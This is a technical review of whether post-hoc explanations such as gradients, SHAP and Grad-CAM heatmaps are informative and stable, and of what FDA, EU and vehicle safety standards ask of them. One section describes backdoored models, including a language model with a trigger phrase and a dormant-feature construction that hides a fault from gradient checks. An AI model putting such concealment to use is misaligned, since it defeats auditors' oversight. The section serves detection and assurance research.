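Even an explanation that is exactly right about one input may reveal nothing about how the model behaves on others. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turned this concern into a theorem. They start with the set $\mathcal F$ of all functions that the model might be, given what the assessor already knows. The prediction $f(x_0)$ rules out some of them and leaves $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation rules out more and leaves $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. They call the explanation informative if

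$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}})$$

where $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how flexible a set of functions $\mathcal G$ is:

$$R_n(\mathcal G) = \mathbb E\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

To compute it, draw $n$ random inputs $x_i$, toss a coin to give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the set that fits those labels best. If the remaining functions fit random labels as well after the explanation as before it, the explanation has not narrowed down the model's behaviour on other inputs. The main results are:

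| Explanation | What the assessor knows about the model | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable, outputs between −1 and 1 | no |
| Gradient | differentiable and always within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function | no |
| Gradient | limits on the slope and on how fast the gradient changes | yes |
| Gradient with guaranteed local stability | limit on the slope | yes |
| SHAP | decision tree of any depth | no |
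| SHAP | decision tree of limited depth | yes, for large enough $n$ |

We can prove the first row by taking the function that best fits the coin tosses and changing it in a tiny region around $x_0$ so that its gradient there matches the explanation. The sampled inputs lie outside that region, so the changed function fits them as well as the original.

SHAP uses a much larger part of the input space, but it has a similar gap. Its values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can fit all the sampled inputs using tiny regions that contain no inputs sharing a feature value with $x_0$, while keeping the same average output and the same SHAP values at $x_0$.

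A limit on curvature prevents the bending. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then for any step $\delta$

$$\big|f(x_0+\delta)-f(x_0)-\nabla f(x_0)\cdot\delta\big|\le\tfrac12\beta\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

With a gradient of length 1 and $\beta = 100$, a step of 0.01 along the gradient should raise the output by 0.01, give or take 0.005. For a step of 0.1, the prediction is 0.1, give or take 0.5, which is useless. An explanation can therefore be informative in the formal sense and still provide very little information about inputs as far away as those in an assessor's claim. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not measure how much information an explanation carries.

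Local stability can replace the overall limit on curvature. The developer guarantees a radius $r$ and a rate $\delta$ (now a number, not a step) such that any two inputs $x$ and $y$ within $r$ of $x_0$ satisfy

$$\lVert h(x)-h(y)\rVert\le\delta\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

where $h$ is the explanation. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ meets this condition only up to the kink, about 0.007 away, so with sensor noise of 0.01 per feature the guarantee would not cover most readings.

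Stability helps here only because the gradient already depends on the model. An edge detector can meet the same condition and still be uninformative, because it gives the same result for every function in $\mathcal F$. Fidelity alone is not enough either. Günther and colleagues give the example of an "explanation" that repeats the model's output, which is perfectly faithful but adds no information.

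### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes an exactly computed explanation, which makes the negative results stronger, since an approximation can hardly contain more information. It covers any numerical input, including images, though Günther and colleagues did not study images specifically. Collecting more gradients does not help as long as the set of possible functions stays so large, because the functions can be bent in the same way around every input.

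The weak point is the choice of $\mathcal F$. An assessor usually knows more than that a network is differentiable, and may know its architecture, training data and test results, which rule out many strange functions. An explanation can also be useful without proving anything, as when LIME's weight on the word "Posting" pointed to a fault in the training data.

The definition is also stricter than the standard applied to most safety evidence. Günther and colleagues prove that rules such as "inputs in this region get the same class" are uninformative for trees of any depth unless they hold without exception. By the same reasoning, knowing that a model misses exactly 0.2% of stop signs would be uninformative, because a complicated enough function could have its misses anywhere. Yet a safety case can rest on such a figure. The theorem therefore rules out strict deductions from a local explanation,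 but not using the explanation as statistical evidence over a defined population of inputs.

An auditor needs supporting information to interpret a heatmap. Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses unless the developer asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. The auditor then has to check that assertion. A few stable-looking examples are not enough, because local stability must hold for every input within the radius. Checking also matters because someone who supplies explanations can deliberately make them misleading.

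### Does the ranking of networks depend on the method?

Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Elangovan and Ting cite a study in which 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations. They also cite LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 metrics, in which conflicting metrics made the method rankings unreliable. In their own experiment, they test whether the choice of method also changes which network looks more stable.

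Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They adjusted only the final layer for the first ten passes through the training data, then fine-tuned the whole network for ten more. They compared heatmaps from pass 8 and pass 19 on the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. They produced the heatmaps with Grad-CAM++ and with LayerCAM, which weights each cell of the activation grid by its own gradient. The table gives the IoU between the regions highlighted at the two passes.

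| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 ranks first with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 ranks first with Grad-CAM++. Only the top two networks change places, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal.

Even that swap depends heavily on the averaging, which gives rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, with at most 141 images, accounts for 53% of each average. Without tuberculosis and with the other weights unchanged, DenseNet201 leads with both methods, 0.79 to 0.78 with LayerCAM and 0.77 to 0.59 with Grad-CAM++. If every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM is only 0.019. Pneumonia is the only class for which the two networks' ranking differs between the methods.

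The choice of metric matters more than the choice of method. Elangovan and Ting also report the ordinary correlation between the heatmaps, which ranks the three networks in the opposite order to IoU for both methods. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 has the highest IoU but the lowest correlation, at 0.220. Broad heatmaps could produce this combination. If each highlighted region covered a random 80% of the image, the expected IoU would already be about 0.67.

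The experiment measures how heatmaps change during fine-tuning, not under input noise, so it is unclear whether a high IoU is good. Fine-tuning changed the weights, and a faithful explanation should also change if the network started to use different evidence. An edge detector would score 1 because it doesn't use the weights at all. That would be stability by Elangovan and Ting's measure, but Adebayo and colleagues would consider it a failure. DenseNet201's heatmaps may also have stayed similar because the network itself changed less. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose only from 0.935 to 0.941, while InceptionV3's rose from 0.77 to 0.97.

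The comparison between methods still supports the narrower conclusion that stability depends on the attribution method. For the same InceptionV3 networks and COVID-19 images, the IoU was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. A claim that a network's explanations are stable therefore has to name the method, as Elangovan and Ting want manufacturers to do in regulatory submissions. However, the search by Zhang and colleagues showed that agreement between methods would not prove fidelity.

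### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists

Some earlier chest X-ray studies compared heatmaps with expert judgement instead. Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings. All seven located the findings less accurately than radiologists did, according to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-led the study, concluded that the heatmaps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The researchers suspected that low resolution contributed to the errors, because software enlarged heatmaps of 14 × 14 cells to fit images that were typically 2,000 × 2,000 pixels.

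According to Elangovan and Ting's summary, Arun and colleagues (2021) also found that heatmaps from InceptionV3 were more useful than those from DenseNet-121, and that reproducibility across the two architectures was consistently low.

These studies test whether heatmaps are plausible, meaning whether they mark findings where radiologists do. A heatmap that fails this test may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network used something other than the diseased area, such as a hospital's label in the corner of the film, which would be a valuable warning. A program that outlined lung disease without using the network at all could match the radiologists perfectly. The studies are good evidence against showing such heatmaps to doctors as markers of disease, but they do not establish whether the heatmaps are faithful to the network.

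### The case for looking beyond predictions

If explanations are so hard to verify, an assessor might prefer to rely on prediction tests alone. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that such tests can miss a dangerous fault. Their proof uses a dormant feature $v$ that is zero in all the test data. The sound model computes a score $s(x)$ and ignores $v$. The compromised model computes

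$$s'(x) = s(x) + W v$$

Since $v = 0$ in every test, the two models give identical test outputs, so accuracy, calibration and every other measure computed from the test inputs, labels and outputs are identical too. But the gradient with respect to $v$ is 0 in the sound model and $W$ in the compromised one. If $v$ becomes 1 in use, the compromised model's score jumps by $W$.

Shakhovska and colleagues checked this on a synthetic task with $W = 8$. In their logistic model, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so a jump of 8 raises a probability of 1% to 97%. The two models made identical predictions in the test, but in use the compromised model's accuracy was 0.41 and the sound model's was 0.82. The faults can also be nearly undetectable when they are slightly active during testing. When $v$ was allowed to vary in the test data with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, the share of cases in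 which the model's set of plausible answers included the right one changed by less than 0.005.

In a vehicle, $v$ could represent a particular stop-sign sticker that never appears in the test images. The proof shows that more testing on sticker-free images would never reveal the fault. It does not show how common such faults are, and it does not apply to a tester who adds stickers.

It also supports attributions less than the paper's title suggests. The plain gradient shows the fault, but several popular methods do not. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between $v$ and its baseline. Since $v$ is zero in every test image, a zero baseline gives it a score of zero. Shapley values that use zero for missing features also give $v$ a score of zero, because adding it never changes the output.

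A small change to the construction defeats the plain gradient too. Replace $Wv$ with

$$2W\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v-\tfrac12\big)$$

This term still adds $W$ when $v = 1$, but its value and gradient are zero at $v = 0$ and stay zero for any change smaller than ½. The sound and compromised models then have the same predictions and gradients on all test data, and the gradients are equally stable around each test input. An assessor could tell the two models apart only by examining the weights or by testing inputs with larger values of $v$. The theorem therefore supports giving assessors access to the model's internals and testing beyond normal conditions, but not a general requirement for heatmaps.

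The experiments by Shakhovska and colleagues have the same limit. The researchers trained a language model to react to a rare trigger phrase, and at high enough doses the phrase changed the model's answer in at least 99% of the targeted cases. Prediction tests on clean text showed almost no sign of this behavior. Integrated Gradients didn't reveal it on the same text either, which the researchers report as a boundary case.

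Shakhovska and colleagues got a more favourable result with a simpler text classifier. As they planted a cue in more of its training messages, the share of messages an attacker could make it misclassify rose from 28% to 88%. Accuracy on the validation data also rose, from 0.73 to 0.89, because the cue made those messages easier to classify. The model's overall attribution profile drifted away from that of a clean reference model. The paper calls closeness to this reference "fidelity", but it measures how much the model has changed, not whether the explanation is correct.

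The drift rose from 0.10 to 0.18, closely tracking the attack. But the study's limit for an acceptable profile is 0.20, so even the most heavily compromised model would have passed. A lower limit might catch it but could also reject sound models, because retraining alone can change a network's attributions considerably. Setting a limit for a real product would require knowing the normal spread among sound versions of that product and having a trustworthy reference model to compare them with.

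## What do medical device regulators ask of explanations?

Neither US nor EU law requires a medical device to produce heatmaps or any other attribution. If a manufacturer includes attributions, regulators expect the manufacturer to check that they do not mislead users. None of the rules and guidance discussed below limits how much an explanation may change under input noise. The most detailed proposal for testing explanations comes from four FDA researchers and is not agency policy.

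These documents differ in legal force. Statutes and regulations bind manufacturers, but FDA guidance does not. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), an FDA draft guidance, states that "should" means recommended, not required, and that manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Draft guidance carries less weight than final guidance because the FDA publishes it for comment and may still change it. Research papers by agency staff bind no one, including the FDA.

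### Binding law in the United States

US device law applies to the product as a whole. A manufacturer must show that the design meets users' needs and the intended use, under real or simulated conditions. The labelling must enable users to operate the device safely. Since February 2026, most of the detailed quality rules have come from the international standard ISO 13485, which the FDA considers substantially similar to its earlier rules. The current rules cover a heatmap that is part of the product, though they do not single out attributions. If a heatmap leads radiologists to dismiss correct findings, the manufacturer has a design problem, as it would with a confusing alarm.

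Explanations matter more directly for software that may not count as a device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some software that gives recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* notes that software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so a chest X-ray classifier is ineligible however good its heatmaps are. A program that recommends treatments based on patient records might qualify.

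In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its interpretation of that condition. According to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?*, a summary of the software's general approach is now enough if it lets the professional understand the basis for the recommendation. The summary need not include an attribution, but a manufacturer could use one to argue that its software meets the condition. If the argument succeeds, the FDA does not review the software or check the attribution's fidelity.

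### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA published its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025, and the recommendations may still change. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the guidance on the "B-list", for documents the agency will finish if resources permit. It was still a draft in April 2026, when MedTech Dive reported that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, planned to issue a final version. Earlier that year, the FDA's commissioner had announced plans to eliminate at least half of the agency's software and digital health guidance but had not named the documents, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products*.

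In the draft, "transparency" means giving users relevant information about a device's design and performance in a form they can understand and act on. Most of this information concerns training data, accuracy in different groups of patients and known limitations. The draft gives heatmaps as an example of a display that users can turn on or off. The manufacturer should describe such displays, who can change the settings and how they might affect decisions. The labelling should explain any visualisation that adds context to the model's output.

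The FDA warns that explainability tools "could also significantly mislead users" unless manufacturers design and validate them well for their intended users. It therefore recommends testing them, but doesn't specify a metric, a noise level or a pass mark. It also accepts that it may not be feasible to explain a complex neural network well enough for users to fully understand its recommendations.

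A fictitious example in the draft shows that a device doesn't have to explain its results. The software screens for "Disease X" using recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It reports that the disease is present, that it is unlikely, or that the recording is too poor to use. It doesn't explain individual results, but in the example it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, as clearance requires.

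### Applying the FDA's test methods to heatmaps

The draft's advice on validating a device's outputs could also help a manufacturer test its heatmaps. The FDA recommends checking, as appropriate to the risk, how well a model performs under foreseeable changes in its input. For image classifiers, it mentions shifts, rotations, changes in light and random noise, especially when the device relies on an ordinary smartphone camera. A manufacturer could compute heatmaps during the same tests with little extra work.

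The draft also describes precision studies, which measure how much a device's output varies when someone repeats a measurement. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the agreement under different conditions, such as on several scanners. One summary is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean $\mu$. If $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between repeated scans on one scanner and $\sigma_s$ the standard deviation between scanners, then

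$$\text{same scanner: } 100\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu}\,\% \qquad\qquad \text{different scanners: } 100\,\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_s^2}}{\mu}\,\%$$

To apply this to a heatmap, the tester must first reduce the heatmap to a number, such as the share of the total score inside a known lesion. Suppose that share averages 0.60 for a test object, with $\sigma_r = 0.03$ and $\sigma_s = 0.09$. The variation is 5% on one scanner but about 16% across scanners, so a study on a single machine would make the heatmap look about three times as steady as it is across hospitals. The study would still not show that the heatmap is right. The FDA similarly notes that ordinary precision studies do not compare a device's output with the true diagnosis.

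Two other recommendations would prevent manufacturers from overstating stability. Manufacturers should set the criteria for success before the study begins and judge success by a confidence limit, not just by the measured value. Suppose a manufacturer requires at least 90% of heatmaps to keep half of their top pixels under scanner noise. If 142 of 150 heatmaps do so, the measured rate is 95%, but this fails because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is just under 90%, whereas 143 would pass.

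The FDA also warns that rejecting poor-quality images can make a device look more accurate, because some of those images may be difficult cases. The agency recommends reporting how many images the device rejected and recalculating its accuracy as if it had got all of them wrong. The same applies to a heatmap test that leaves out images whose predictions changed.

For devices that help doctors interpret images, the main evidence usually comes from reader studies, which compare doctors' performance with and without the device. When the device shows both a prediction and a heatmap, this comparison measures their combined effect. Measuring the heatmap's effect separately requires a third condition, in which doctors see only the prediction.

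### What cleared devices disclose

The FDA publishes summaries of most authorised devices, but they may not identify the attribution method. The draft recommends that a summary describe how the device uses AI, the type of model and its limitations, the development and test data, the statistical confidence in its predictions, and any plans to update it. Neither this list nor the draft's example of a model card (an optional short summary of a device's main characteristics) includes the explanation method or how it was tested. Hospitals may learn more from the labelling than outside researchers can from the public summary.

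In 2024, McNamara, Yi and Lotter examined FDA-cleared devices for interpreting medical images. Elangovan and Ting cite their study as evidence that explainability varies substantially between these devices. This variation is unsurprising, since the FDA doesn't require any particular explanation. It also means a hospital can infer little from clearance alone about whether a device's heatmaps are stable or faithful.

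### Four criteria from FDA researchers

Lago and colleagues propose four criteria for evaluating the explanations that medical devices give to doctors.

| Criterion | What it measures | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | whether similar inputs get similar explanations | compare heatmaps before and after noise, rotation or a change in radiation dose |
| Plausibility | whether the explanation matches expert judgement or the known answer | compare the highlighted region with the lesion's location |
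| Fidelity | whether the explanation reflects how the model works | randomise the model's weights, remove highlighted features, or try the method on a model whose reasoning is known |
| Usefulness | whether the explanation helps with the medical task | have doctors perform the task with and without it |

The criteria are in this order because a manufacturer can test the first three on existing data, but testing usefulness requires a study with medical professionals. An explanation should therefore pass the first three tests before the manufacturer asks medical professionals to give their time to a study.

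This order makes sense for deciding what to show a doctor, which is Lago and colleagues' purpose, but it is less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe. They give the example of a heatmap that highlights patient information in the background of an image because the model uses it. The heatmap is implausible but faithful, and it reveals a serious fault. If plausibility comes first, a manufacturer may discard the heatmap before anyone tests its fidelity, so an assessor should test fidelity first.

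Lago and colleagues also designed a scorecard to accompany an explanation method. Its descriptive part covers:

- the method, its type and the software that runs it
- the intended audience, the medical task and the model
- assumptions, limitations and known failures
- the design of the validation study

The second part reports the results for the four criteria. The scorecard would give hospitals and assessors information that the FDA, in its draft, doesn't ask manufacturers to publish.

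### The mammography case

Lago and colleagues tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because the images were synthetic, the exact location of each lesion was known. The model was Faster R-CNN, an object detector that draws boxes around suspected lesions. It was trained on images of fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius. To make the task harder, they tested it on lesions of 5 mm radius, which have about half the area.

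The researchers compared two methods related to Grad-CAM. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and measures how much the output changes. Eigen CAM shows the main pattern in the network's activations. When they varied the radiation dose and rotated the images, the similarity between heatmaps fluctuated notably on all three measures (SSIM, mean squared error and IoU), while the detector's accuracy remained stable.

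The dose test is more realistic than the rotation test. Halving the dose halves the number of photons, which raises the noise relative to the signal by about 41%. The rotations reached 50 degrees in one example, much more than a patient normally moves during a mammogram.

Individual predictions can also change while accuracy stays the same. If ten detected lesions become misses and ten missed lesions become detections, 20 predictions have changed with no effect on accuracy. Some of the heatmap changes may therefore have correctly followed changes in the predictions.

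The plausibility test compared a square around the brightest part of each heatmap with a square around the lesion. Ablation CAM matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM did.

Ablation CAM also scored higher on fidelity. Hiding the region it highlighted made the detector less accurate. Hiding the region Eigen CAM highlighted barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the detector didn't depend on that region.

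However, this test again partly measures plausibility. A separate program that outlined lesions without using the detector would pass, because hiding the lesion makes any detector miss it. Randomising the detector's weights would identify such a program.

One of the published examples is even weaker evidence of fidelity. When the researchers hid the brightest region, the heatmap changed a lot but the prediction did not. They interpret this as a sign of higher fidelity, but an edge detector's output would also change, because the edges in the hidden region disappear. The unchanged prediction suggests that the model didn't need the region or had another source of the same information.

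The case study did not test usefulness. The framework sets no acceptance thresholds, which Lago and colleagues say manufacturers must define and justify for each application. Without thresholds, there is no way to tell whether either method passed the consistency test, and the researchers went on to test both for plausibility and fidelity. The sample of 75 images with lesions would also be small for a safety claim. Even if none had shown a large shift in the heatmap, that would rule out only rates of such shifts above about 4%, at 95% confidence.

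The results are good evidence that heatmaps can shift even when accuracy is stable, which agrees with Repetto and colleagues' experiments on real medical images. These results are much weaker evidence about how often heatmaps shift in hospitals, because they come from one detector and simulated patients.

### Would a new attribution method count as a device change?

If users see a device's explanations, changing the method that produces them is probably a design change, because the FDA counts everything a user sees on a device's display as part of the user interface. An example is replacing Grad-CAM with LayerCAM in a radiologist's viewer. US quality rules require the manufacturer to document, review, approve, and verify or validate a design change before putting it into effect.

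For a cleared device, the manufacturer must also file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A new heatmap method could have such an effect if doctors use the heatmap to find a lesion or to decide whether to trust the prediction. A heatmap that only the developers see is not part of the device, so changing it would not require a submission. None of the FDA documents discussed here specifically addresses a change of heatmap method, so whether one requires a submission depends on how the manufacturer and the FDA judge the risk.

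A manufacturer could settle the question in advance with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that such a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and their possible effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new submission for each one. For example, a plan might allow a switch from Grad-CAM to Grad-CAM++ if the new heatmaps pass stability and fidelity tests that the FDA has already reviewed.

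A plan for retraining the model should include the same tests, even if the attribution method doesn't change. Woerl and colleagues found that networks with almost equal accuracy can produce very different heatmaps. If the plan checks only accuracy, a retrained model could pass even though its heatmaps no longer resemble those the FDA reviewed.

### The proposal to name and fix the method

Elangovan and Ting propose that manufacturers should specify the attribution method in the regulatory submission for any device they claim is explainable. Regulators would check that devices in use still use that method, and manufacturers would have to validate any replacement. Elangovan and Ting base this on their finding that how stable a network appears depends on the attribution method. They worry that a manufacturer could get clearance with Grad-CAM and later give doctors LayerCAM heatmaps that nobody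 has reviewed.

However, their account of existing FDA requirements is inaccurate. They write that recent FDA guidance "requires explainability proportional to clinical risk" and cite the August 2025 guidance on planned changes. The FDA's own summary of that guidance does not mention explainability, and guidance cannot create requirements. The January 2025 draft recommends validating explainability tools and describes the FDA's approach to testing as risk-based, but it doesn't require devices to provide explanations at any level of risk.

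They also cite the FDA's "algorithm locking requirements" as a precedent, but the existing rules on design changes are a better precedent. The FDA allows manufacturers to update models under an agreed plan, and it invites developers of models that update automatically or continuously to discuss them with the agency early. They address the European part of the proposal to the European Medicines Agency, but notified bodies assess ordinary medical devices in Europe.

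These errors weaken the claim that regulators already demand explanations, but not the case for naming the method. No one can reproduce a stability result without knowing which method was used, and naming it takes almost no effort. The scorecard by Lago and colleagues already has a place to record the method.

A submission should state the attribution method's settings as well as its name, because settings can change an attribution as much as the choice of method can. For example, a different baseline can move almost all of an Integrated Gradients attribution from one feature to another. The stated settings should include how the software turns scores into colours. Recording these details with the software version would let a hospital check what it is running.

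Monitoring devices after clearance would be a bigger change. The FDA generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for devices that it clears as equivalent to existing ones. Elangovan and Ting's proposal would therefore add monitoring of the explanation method to many devices that have no plan for monitoring predictive performance. Monitoring both together would make more sense, since a new scanner or a change in the patient population can affect predictions as well as heatmaps.

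Keeping the explanation method unchanged also doesn't make its explanations correct. A manufacturer could satisfy the proposal by naming an edge detector as its method and using it for years. The submission also needs evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model, and manufacturers should remain free to replace a method that turns out to be misleading.

### European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021 and directly binds manufacturers. Under its general requirements, software must perform repeatably and reliably in its intended use, and diagnostic devices must be sufficiently accurate, precise and stable. Manufacturers must also reduce the risk of user error as far as possible and inform users about remaining risks. "Stable" refers to the device's performance, and the Regulation doesn't mention attributions. A misleading heatmap could still breach the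 requirements if it caused foreseeable errors.

Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so a notified body must assess it. The same classification generally makes an AI device "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, which adds duties.

Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. Available interpretation tools are one thing the article says to take into account when interpreting the output.

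Neither article requires an attribution. A manufacturer could try to meet them with well-calibrated probabilities, error rates for different patient groups, example cases and training for doctors. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on systems in a separate list of high-risk uses. An AI system is not on that list merely because it is a medical device, so the right doesn't apply to most devices.

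If the manufacturer relies on heatmaps to help doctors interpret the output, it has to justify them, because the Act requires the technical documentation to assess the measures that help deployers interpret outputs. A heatmap that jumps from one lung to the other under normal scanner noise would be hard to defend as such a measure. So would a stable but unfaithful heatmap, since it would lead doctors to misinterpret the output. As in the United States, the law does not specify a metric or a pass mark.

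These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the deadline for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules may change again before then, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly.

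## What evidence do vehicle safety standards ask for, and can attributions supply it?

Vehicle safety standards mainly call for test results that meet stated requirements, suitable data, and an analysis of what could cause a dangerous failure. Attributions cannot replace any of these. They can help engineers look for causes and check whether a network uses the relevant part of an image, but none of the standards and approval rules below requires a heatmap.

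### Three ISO documents and the AMLAS guidance

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics or software. Manufacturers rate these hazards from A (lowest) to D (highest) and must develop and test more strictly for higher ratings. A network that misses a faded stop sign may not have malfunctioned in this sense, since the chip and the code can both work as designed. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, 2019) noted that the standard does not cover specific properties of machine learning, including its lack of interpretability, and proposed recording these properties in the documents that the standard already requires. A manufacturer can therefore include attributions in those documents, but ISO 26262 does not require them.

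ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because the system cannot cope with a situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. According to *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), the standard sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether they are known. The manufacturer has to find unknown hazards and then reduce the known ones. Much of the evidence is quantitative. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives an example in which the rate of rear-end collisions determines how many kilometres of data an emergency braking system needs. To show with 95% confidence that an event occurs less than once per million kilometres, for instance, a manufacturer needs about 3 million kilometres in which the event does not occur.

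Fresz and colleagues report that ISO 21448 also recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software, to show that its decisions rest on relevant data and not on artefacts. They add that manufacturers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion in their tests. For example, a manufacturer might try to show that a network recognises stop signs by their lettering. But Fresz and colleagues cite no clause, and the standard's guidance on machine learning is in an annex that ISO (2022) labels informative, so the recommendation is probably not a condition of conformity.

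The scope of ISO 21448 also affects which stability tests are relevant. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians, notes that the standard excludes deliberate attacks. Tests with realistic input noise fit its scope, while deliberate image manipulation falls under a separate cybersecurity standard.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, has a lower status than a full international standard, and ISO already lists this one for revision. ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety requirements, data, design, testing and monitoring in use, and it helps manufacturers build a safety argument for each project. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues report in *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) that it treats explainability as a safety-related property in Annex D, which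 is also informative. The specification's requirements include an analysis of how errors arise. For example, fog may expose a weakness in the detector, causing it to miss a sign, and the error then spreads to the rest of the system.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a six-stage method, but it is not a standard. The stages run from defining the scope to deploying the model, and each produces evidence and part of a safety case. Developers must always set requirements for performance and robustness. Interpretability is a "soft constraint" that becomes a safety requirement only if developers can link it to a safety outcome, in which case experts may need to evaluate the explanations. The AMLAS example is an eye-disease system that divides a retinal scan into labelled regions and then bases its diagnosis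 on them. Clinicians can check that the regions make sense without seeing the diagnosis. The regions are the actual input to the diagnosis step, unlike a heatmap computed afterwards.

AMLAS also warns that a mathematical guarantee for tiny changes to one image reveals little about how a network behaves in rain. Stability guarantees for heatmaps have the same limitation.

### Type approval

None of these documents is law, though following them may help a manufacturer obtain type approval. UN Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, and Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Both combine driving tests with an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept and an audit of how it manages safety, but neither requires attributions. The EU's AI Act does not directly change this, because its requirements for high-risk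 systems apply to type-approved vehicles only through later acts under vehicle law.

ISO standards still influence approval. Regulation No. 157, for example, requires auditors to be competent in ISO 26262 and in the earlier version of ISO 21448. An auditor with that background may ask how the manufacturer knows that a detector relies on relevant data, and an attribution could be part of the answer.

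The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving. The drafts require a safety case and an audited safety management system, so a manufacturer needs to check which rules apply when it seeks approval.

### What a stop-sign detector needs besides explanations

The British standards body BSI has published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800. In Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, the component is a camera-based detector of road signs. The analysis starts with how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles and derives requirements such as these:

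| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Detection | correct in 95% of frames with a stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres |
| Position | within 1.2 metres of the sign's true position |
| Overall performance | mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes |
| Robustness | the same precision across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage and obstruction |

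If the 95% requirement is an average over all frames, a detector can meet it by missing one frame in 20 of every sign, or by missing one sign in 20 completely. The first detector still gives the car many chances to see each sign, but the second could lead it to drive through a junction. The test therefore has to count misses per sign as well as per frame.

The developers also need evidence about the data. The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, although the car is meant for the UK. The developers remove signs that UK roads do not use, check that the two cameras are comparable, train the people who label the images and inspect a random sample of their work. They also need images for every viable combination of conditions. The example has six conditions with three or four levels each, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If all were viable and the images were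 spread evenly, each combination would have about 30 images, fewer than one for each of the 43 types of sign. The developers add synthetic images to fill some gaps.

People who did not develop the detector then assemble a separate set of images to verify it, including difficult cases such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. In fog, the detector must do at least as well as a competent human driver. The selected model kept the required precision up to a haze level of 0.5. If that level means a sign loses half its contrast, the standard fog model equates it to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away. At a visibility of 200 metres, the same sign would lose 70% of its contrast, which is beyond the level where the model met the requirement.

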